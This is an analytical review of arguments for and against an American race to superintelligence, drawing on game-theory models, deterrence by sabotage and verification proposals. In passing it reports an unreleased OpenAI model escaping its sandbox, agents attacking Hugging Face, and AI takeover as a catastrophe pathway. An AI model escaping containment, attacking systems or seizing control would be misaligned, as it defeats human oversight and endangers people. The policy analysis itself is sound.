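Aschenbrenner writes the most about what the project would mean for other countries. He says the people working on it will serve "the free world—and all of humanity". He wants close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help build the system, partly because they would provide checks on how America used it. He would also offer to share the benefits with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise that the coalition wouldn't use superintelligence to attack them. In exchange, they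 would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on how they used AI.

Aschenbrenner's offer to countries outside the coalition is real, and more generous than anything in the commission's recommendation. But those countries would have no way to enforce it once they had given up their own projects. Even allies might be unable to hold the United States to its commitments. Aschenbrenner's model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised to pool their nuclear work and not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. By then the United States had the bomb and no longer needed British help.

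An international project could give other countries a firmer position, because they would share control from the start. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments might develop AGI together and what the best feasible version would look like, though Forethought doesn't plan to take most of the work further. Sharing control wouldn't guarantee that the system served everyone, since the governments could still favour their own citizens. But they would have to agree on whom it served before they finished building it, while each could still withdraw.

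## Objections from international relations: how rivals would respond

Besides speeding up its own work, a rival that learned of an American AGI project could steal the American models, sabotage the data centres or go to war before the project succeeded. International-relations scholars who oppose a race for superintelligence worry most about these responses, which could happen whether or not American leaders are sincere about democracy.

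### Why good intentions don't reassure a rival

A security dilemma can leave every state less secure even if none wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem in 1978, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by different authors, applies it to AI. Sarah Kreps follows Jervis in blaming uncertainty. If a state can't tell whether a rival's new technology is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself. This frightens the rival, and eventually one of them may decide that striking now is safer than facing a stronger enemy later.

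AI makes the uncertainty worse because outsiders can't assess code, data or the use of a private computing cluster as easily as they can count missiles. The same data centre could be used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks.

A government's promise to use AI well does little to reassure a rival, because the government can change its intentions much faster than the rival can rebuild its defences. In 2025 the American government changed its stated purpose from defending democracy to "global dominance", while its companies kept the same chips. Aschenbrenner refuses to rely on China's good intentions, and a Chinese official could likewise refuse to rely on America's.

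Promising to spread democracy may alarm China's leaders more than making no promise, because democracy in China would mean the Communist Party's leaders losing power. In his 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that a democratic lead in AI could bring an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. If Chinese leaders think he means it, they have more reason to be afraid than if they think he is using democracy only as cover for selling software.

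A state's intentions do affect how threatening its power seems to others. Americans worry far more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's, although Britain has more. But Americans' trust in Britain comes from decades of alliance, which the United States and China don't have.

### How the case for racing invites an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using the racers' own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival. They argue that without these assumptions, the United States would have no strong reason to race.

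The advantage would be decisive only if it arrived too quickly for other states to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that understood this would have to act before the American project succeeded, because afterwards it could not defend itself. It might hack the project, bomb data centres and chip factories, or even use a few nuclear weapons. All-out war with the United States would be as bad for the rival as American superintelligence, but its leaders might think they could keep a limited attack from escalating.

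Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival hasn't realised what superintelligence could do. They reply that it then wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. They think this is unlikely to work, because a project of this size needs conspicuous amounts of power, chips and staff.
- The rival thinks it can win. The race would then have to be very close, which would leave no spare time to make the system safe.

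Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal American AI research, China keeps pace and the American effort partly defeats its own purpose. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

This is a good reply to someone as confident as Aschenbrenner. It is less effective against Amodei, who isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would fail. A rival who was equally unsure would have less reason to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman also dismiss their first condition too quickly. An American official might want to race because China hasn't yet grasped the stakes but soon will. That would have been a reasonable reading of China's plans in 2024, but it became less so once the Communist Party's theory journal was writing about an intelligence explosion in November 2026.

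### A trust dilemma beside a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of winning makes the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. People often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this would require racing to be each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

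The table uses their numbers for the trust dilemma, with the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The prisoner's dilemma is the same except that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2.

| What the two countries do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
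| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back in the trust dilemma, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China holds back in the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 12 by racing, so it races. China reasons the same way, and both end up with 1. An executive who says he would gladly stop if everyone else did is therefore describing a trust dilemma, even if he calls it something else.

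The payoffs also determine how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States expects 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident, and at 9.9 it would need about 91%. The claim that weak inspections are enough therefore depends on winning the race being nearly as bad as losing it.

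Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If the officials consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence even though this endangers humanity. Inspections that cut the Chinese risk to 5% would reverse their decision, but a public promise would not, because no ordinary penalty for breaking it matters as much as a state's survival.

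Researchers at RAND have used both kinds of model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon used the pessimistic one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. We can't tell from game theory which model is right, because that depends on how dangerous winning would be and how dangerous the players believe it to be.

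### Leaders and citizens may want different things

A state's preferences are those of the people who run it, and winning alone may suit them better than it suits everyone else. Katzke and Futerman warn of war and loss of control, and also that a successful American project could destroy liberal democracy by giving the few people in charge of the superintelligence a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Most Americans therefore have a reason not to race, but that advantage could be a reason for a president who wanted to stay in office to do so.

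So a leader deciding whether to race can see one of the three dangers as a reward, but not nuclear war or an uncontrollable AI, since either could kill him along with everyone else. Suppose he values mutual restraint at 10, dominance at 15 and disaster at 0. He would race alone if he thought the chance of disaster was below one in three, even if his citizens valued that dominance at only 2.

This objection weakens the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* but does not refute it. Leaders who take the dangers seriously could still prefer restraint, but ambitious or overconfident ones might not, and inspections would then have to be much better than Katzke and Futerman suppose. It also means that foreigners have a stake in American checks and balances. If Congress and the courts could stop a president from using superintelligence for himself, he would have less to gain from winning the race, and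 Beijing would have slightly more reason to believe an American promise to hold back.

### Losing the race, or starting a war

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also think racing is dangerous, but are less sure that it would lead to a preventive attack. They first argue that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. If American talk of a race provoked China into a serious effort, Americans could end up under the Chinese dominance they had raced to prevent.

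One objection is that an AI race could cause a war that nobody planned. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Two countries could also go to war because each expected to win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and a country might not know that its enemy had already hacked its weapons.

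A deliberate attack seems less likely to Rendall and colleagues. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be an extreme response to something that looked like ordinary research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

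Nuclear history supports their caution. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, though China was then much weaker than the United States. One decision can't show what a frightened government would do about superintelligence, but it does suggest that Katzke and Futerman move too quickly from "an attack would be rational" to "an attack is likely". Even so, a small chance of nuclear war would be a major drawback of racing, and the temptation to attack would be greatest just before one side succeeded.

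### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no country can bid for total dominance through AI without its rivals disabling the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They are not opposed to competing with China. Schmidt chaired the commission that called AI a values competition in 2021, Wang ran a company that sold AI to the Pentagon, and all three want America to make more of its own chips and drones.

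Rivals would start with espionage. Next they could secretly tamper with training data or model weights so that a costly new model turned out disappointing. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then attack the data centre with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending against all this would be very hard. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get at it. A government that understood this would not try to win dominance through AI.

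Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this kind of standoff, but that it has to be maintained. They want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They see the standoff as temporary, a way to gain time to develop better methods of checking what rivals are doing.

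Hendrycks and colleagues object to an AGI Manhattan Project for the same reason. A secret compound in the American desert would be visible to satellites and easy to attack, and China wouldn't wait to receive American orders. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Shutting them out for security reasons would send much of that talent abroad, while keeping them would make secrecy harder. A voluntary moratorium seems equally hopeless to them, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and nobody could check that they had stopped developing them.

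*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like MAIM may arise by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and had the means to sabotage them. It cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage a dangerous project, but they are poor evidence that sabotage would be safe between the United States and China, because neither Iran nor Nazi Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them despite the sabotage.

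*Superintelligence Strategy* presents missiles as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that they could become the only means available. If AI made data centres very hard to hack and spies easy to catch, each side would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing. There is also no clear line to enforce, because a dangerous AI project may look like the next version of a commercial product, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown in September 2026 didn't include fear of Chinese sabotage. Covert sabotage could be happening, but it can't deter companies that don't notice it.

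In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens instead of threatening rivals. They want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, and aim neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. This should alarm China less than a bid for dominance, though even defences can look threatening if they weaken a rival's ability to retaliate.

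### Whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage

All these warnings depend on the belief that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon rejects that belief in his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent by accepting more risk.

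To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Nobody could rehearse the thousands of steps involved, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. The enemy could make it harder by using decoys or choosing targets at random. Missile defences also wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into the country. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

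If Fearon is right, the United States has much less reason to race for AI, and China has much less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people who try to predict a superintelligence's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon persuasively answers that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, it makes no sense to race for it, because no safeguard would be strong enough for us to trust "even one's own government" with such power. Someone who uses the gorilla comparison to argue for an American lead has to explain why Congress could restrain such power when an army couldn't.

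Fearon is most convincing about invasion and conquest. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could wreck a rival's power grid or economy while leaving its nuclear weapons intact. Fearon thinks a nuclear power could still resist blackmail over its most vital interests, but the state leading in AI could probably get its way on many smaller ones. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. A government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it might attack anyway.

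### Whether a clear lead would calm rivals

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly so that it can offer China a deal. He thinks China would accept because it couldn't catch up.

Rendall and colleagues think this leaves out the hardest part. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accept American rules or lose a conflict without doing more damage than Americans could bear. Washington would also have to want safety rules once it had won, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants them.

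The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, is the closest historical test. The Soviet Union didn't attack, which supports Aschenbrenner. But it didn't accept a lasting American lead, and used spies and a crash programme to end the monopoly. Crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba followed. A lead in AI might last longer, but ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months suggests the current one is much shorter.

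Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. Fast progress that rivals could observe would shorten it. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that start from misunderstanding. Speed would help only if rivals could see the progress, and a race encourages secrecy. Kreps admits that a state that disclosed its progress while its rival hid its own could put itself at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore supports publishing test results and the scale of computing power more than an American lead.

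### Checking an agreement

Arms-control treaties are rare partly because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal secrets that would help its rivals in a war. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this problem is especially severe for AI, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They would settle for common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

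Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and nobody's economy would depend on it yet. Their argument fits a secret government project better than it fits what companies are doing. If superintelligence arrives through a series of better commercial models, there may be no obvious moment when ordinary business becomes a forbidden project.

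Miles Brundage, a co-author of the collection and a former OpenAI researcher, suggests counting chips. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if inspectors know what most of a country's chips were doing, they can estimate the most that the rest could have trained. He calls the unexplained computing capacity "dark compute". The count could miss chips that a country rents abroad, and nobody can tell from outside a building whether the chips in it are doing civilian or military work. Hardware that reports its own use might help, but engineers would still have to develop it and governments would have to trust it.

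Better algorithms would also make chip counting less effective over time. If a hidden project needs 10% of a country's chips today and algorithms become twice as efficient every year, it would need just over 1% after three years. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip counting could therefore support an agreement for some years, but probably not forever. Those years would be useful, but past treaties took years to negotiate, so governments would have to start well before they were sure they needed one.

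### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, and Trump claimed "joint guardrails" in November. Both are modest evidence for the trust dilemma, because they suggest that the two governments see some dangers they would rather avoid together, as they did in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily they could misjudge each other. Having a working AI channel before a crisis of that size would be an improvement.

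But a government gives up very little by reporting accidents, and one that intended to race would have good reason to do it. It would want to know if its rival had lost control of an AI, and talks might persuade the rival to relax. The same goes for sharing safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons even though, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent their unauthorised use.

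Inspections would be better evidence. Each government could let the other's experts check how one large data centre uses its chips, then extend the arrangement if it worked. Even a government that secretly planned to race could agree to one inspection, but it would find each additional one harder to accept.

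## Objections from AI safety writers: haste and loss of control

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. Max Tegmark made this objection in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, his reply to Amodei's entente strategy. He wrote that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States fights China in an AGI race.

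### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark calls the AGI race a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either of them finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will skimp on safety.

He expects disaster mainly because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi to keep quiet about his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and he considers research on controlling such systems extremely primitive.

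Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he will say it is lying, because a company with a real plan would have reason to share it. Even if it lost the race, it would be better off with the winner's AGI under control. But a company might hide a plan that also revealed how to build more capable models. In 2024, the lack of a published plan was decent evidence that nobody had solved the problem, but weaker evidence that nobody would solve it in time. Tegmark bases that second claim on his own judgement after running a safety research group at MIT since 2017. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI could escape human control, but they expect to prevent it.

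His objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He mentions that tobacco and oil companies also invented arguments against regulation, then sets the matter aside. Someone who thinks American leaders are completely sincere about democracy could still accept everything he says about control.

Instead of racing, Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as builders of nuclear reactors do. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and could coordinate them later.

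This plan needs less trust than a treaty, but regulators would have to distinguish tools from more dangerous systems. Tegmark's definition of a tool would probably exclude the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, along with many of the products AI companies most want to sell. A government that feared its rival more than AI would also be tempted to relax its standards. One commenter on the essay thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism.

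### What haste does to safety research

Tegmark's argument requires control to be very unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for less in *Against racing to AGI*, where they grant for much of the argument that AGI is coming soon and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

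- An AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A small group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand so much work to obedient AI systems that they no longer control their own institutions.

Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the five dangers, that of an AI with the wrong goals. If each of the five had a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. But some of this danger exists whether or not anyone races, so the decision whether to race depends on how much danger racing adds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it adds a lot, but they don't measure how much.

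Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing AI down would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they will probably know less when the dangerous generation arrives. Companies could make up for this by putting more people and computing power into safety, but a race gives them reasons to do the opposite.

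A race can also make existing safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests that detect when a model is becoming too dangerous to handle, and these help very little if the developer can't risk stopping. A race also leaves less time for laws and public debate, and competitors keep secrets from the public in order to keep them from each other. A country that races to protect democracy may therefore leave its own voters less able to decide what happens.

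Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that rapid self-improvement by AI would guarantee a decisive advantage. Such self-improvement might put one country far ahead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its AI.

They summarise their argument in a table of payoffs, which they revise as they go. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Assumptions | Neither races | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
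|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' own | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A decisive advantage is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The racers' assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma, and the last row is a trust dilemma. Even in the trust dilemma, a country does better to race if its rival is racing, getting a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a rival is less likely to race if the country holds back.

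They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. That could make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival, but only if one country's restraint made extinction less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which everyone suffers the same disaster no matter who causes it. In that model, the disaster counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so making it worse deters nobody. Officials who hear that AI could kill everyone may race anyway unless they believe their own restraint would reduce the risk.

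### How fear of a rival reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how rivals trade safety for speed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

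Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. That costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

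*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is less than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams and *µ* at 0.6, dropping every precaution helps a team more than any advantage in capability. If enmity is 0.4, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the teams and the technology stay the same but the teams' opinion of each other worsens, raising enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%.

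The democracy-versus-autocracy framing directly affects this parameter. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny should put *e* close to 1. A Chinese official who has heard American leaders promise global dominance might do the same. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." He may be right, and the model can't be used to settle that. But if the model is sound, even a justified fear makes everyone less careful, and exaggerating the fear makes them less careful for no reason.

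More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 70%, higher than for two teams with twice the enmity. A race among five American companies could therefore be more dangerous than a bitter race between two national projects.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model's teams choose once, can't negotiate, and can eliminate all risk if they want to. None of this is true of AI companies. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page about the model, suggested that developers might need some safety just to make AI that works in the real world. That would limit how far they could cut safety, but it wouldn't protect against dangers that customers don't notice.

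### How much risk a victory is worth

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much danger someone should accept for a better chance of winning. Suppose a democratic victory is worth 1, a rival's victory is worth *v*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Without racing, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if there is no catastrophe, the democracy has a 60% chance of winning. Racing raises that 60% to 80%, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to *r*.

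Not racing is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*), and racing is worth (1 − *r*) × (0.8 + 0.2*v*). If *v* is 0.5, not racing is worth 0.72 and racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − *r*), so racing pays as long as *r* is below 20%. The limit is very different for other values of *v*:

| Value of a rival's victory | Racing pays if the total risk of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 32.5% |
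| −0.5 | 48.6% |

In the last row, a rival's victory is worse than a catastrophe. Someone might believe this if they would rather see humanity end than live under a permanent dictatorship. Such a person would race even if racing had nearly a 50% chance of killing everyone. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In this example, officials who thought badly enough of the other side could accept that risk without any error in reasoning.

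The limit also depends on how China responds. If China speeds up too, and racing raises the chance of winning from 0.6 to only 0.65, the limit at *v* = 0.5 falls from 20% to about 12.7%. If China fully keeps pace, no extra risk is worth taking.

People in other countries may have a lower limit than Americans on the risk they would accept, because they face the same catastrophe but gain less from an American victory. Suppose a Kenyan values a Chinese victory at 0.5, as an American does, but an American one at only 0.7. Racing is then good for her only if the total risk is below about 15.5%. At a risk of 18%, racing would be good for the American but not for the Kenyan, and only the American's government would decide whether to race.

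### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Defenders of a democratic lead reply that racing needn't increase the risk, because a country that is well ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports them. In the version where all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.5.

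Cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 has the same effect as doubling the lead. A politician who wins support for a bigger lead by convincing everyone that a Chinese victory would be intolerable might raise enmity enough to leave the country no safer.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but exposed the person who chose it to more risk. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose it. They weren't governments, and they risked only their own losses. But if governments behave similarly, a big American lead would leave Chinese developers behind and make them less careful, and an uncontrollable Chinese AI would endanger Americans too.

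In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it now trained its frontier models without live internet access.

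Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more employees. It fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, so it didn't lose all of the six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on making the next one more capable.

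The companies clearly could use extra time for safety, but it is less clear that their lead over China gave them that time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of that lead over China, but could be half of a three-month lead over another American company. Google, meanwhile, released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

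A national lead doesn't automatically give any one company time to be careful. American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Otherwise, a public-spirited company at the front may have less time than the country as a whole.

OpenAI also paused training without being comfortably ahead. Liu (2026), in *Slamming on the Brakes, OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that investors were complaining at the time that OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. The pause followed a month of security incidents, which suggests that visible danger mattered more than the size of the lead. Liu also reports a suspicion that companies might cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders couldn't distinguish from real safety pauses.

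These delays of two or six weeks were far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. They show that some pauses are possible despite competition, but not that companies would stop for as long as safety required.

### Whether one developer can hold back alone

Another reply is that restraint fails unless everyone joins in. According to a report that Fudan University summarises, a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without making the world safer. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

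The rest of the industry didn't stop. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026. By NDTV's own count, the big American companies launched or updated at least ten to twelve. These figures include small variants, so they are better evidence of how busy the companies were than of how quickly AI was improving. A company that holds back can still prevent its own accidents, though not anyone else's.

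For a whole country, slowing down alone looks more practical than this reply suggests. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own companies and may not need an agreement with China, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. It adds that each improvement requires several times more computing power than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than people expect. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view, which is more convincing about a long halt than about a short delay.

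The New Indian Express describes a recent model in which the leading country pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, but not when its chips are cut off. This suggests that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing could protect an American slowdown better than export controls alone. But the model is simplified, and real chip shortages do slow companies down.

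Newer research also suggests that restraint depends on what rivals can see. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when their capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues had found instead that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. Firms that meet repeatedly can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it.

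### Whether safer developers should be in front

If someone is going to build AGI anyway, it seems better for the most careful developer to build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if America builds AGI first and 20% if China does. If America has a 60% chance of being first, the overall risk is 14%. If racing raises that chance to 80% and America stays just as careful, the risk falls to 12%. But if haste adds more than two percentage points to the overall risk, racing makes the world less safe, even though American developers were twice as safe to begin with.

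Some evidence suggests that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk says American companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has disclosed similar, less serious incidents of its own. Elections don't make engineers careful, though they may help voters demand safety laws. In 2026 the elected president opposed slowing down (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*), and the most visible American restraint came from companies.

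Anthropic argues that a careful company near the front can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei says companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it persuaded them to join Anthropic. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his September plan within 48 hours. Endorsing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but the endorsements suggest that a leading company can influence its rivals.

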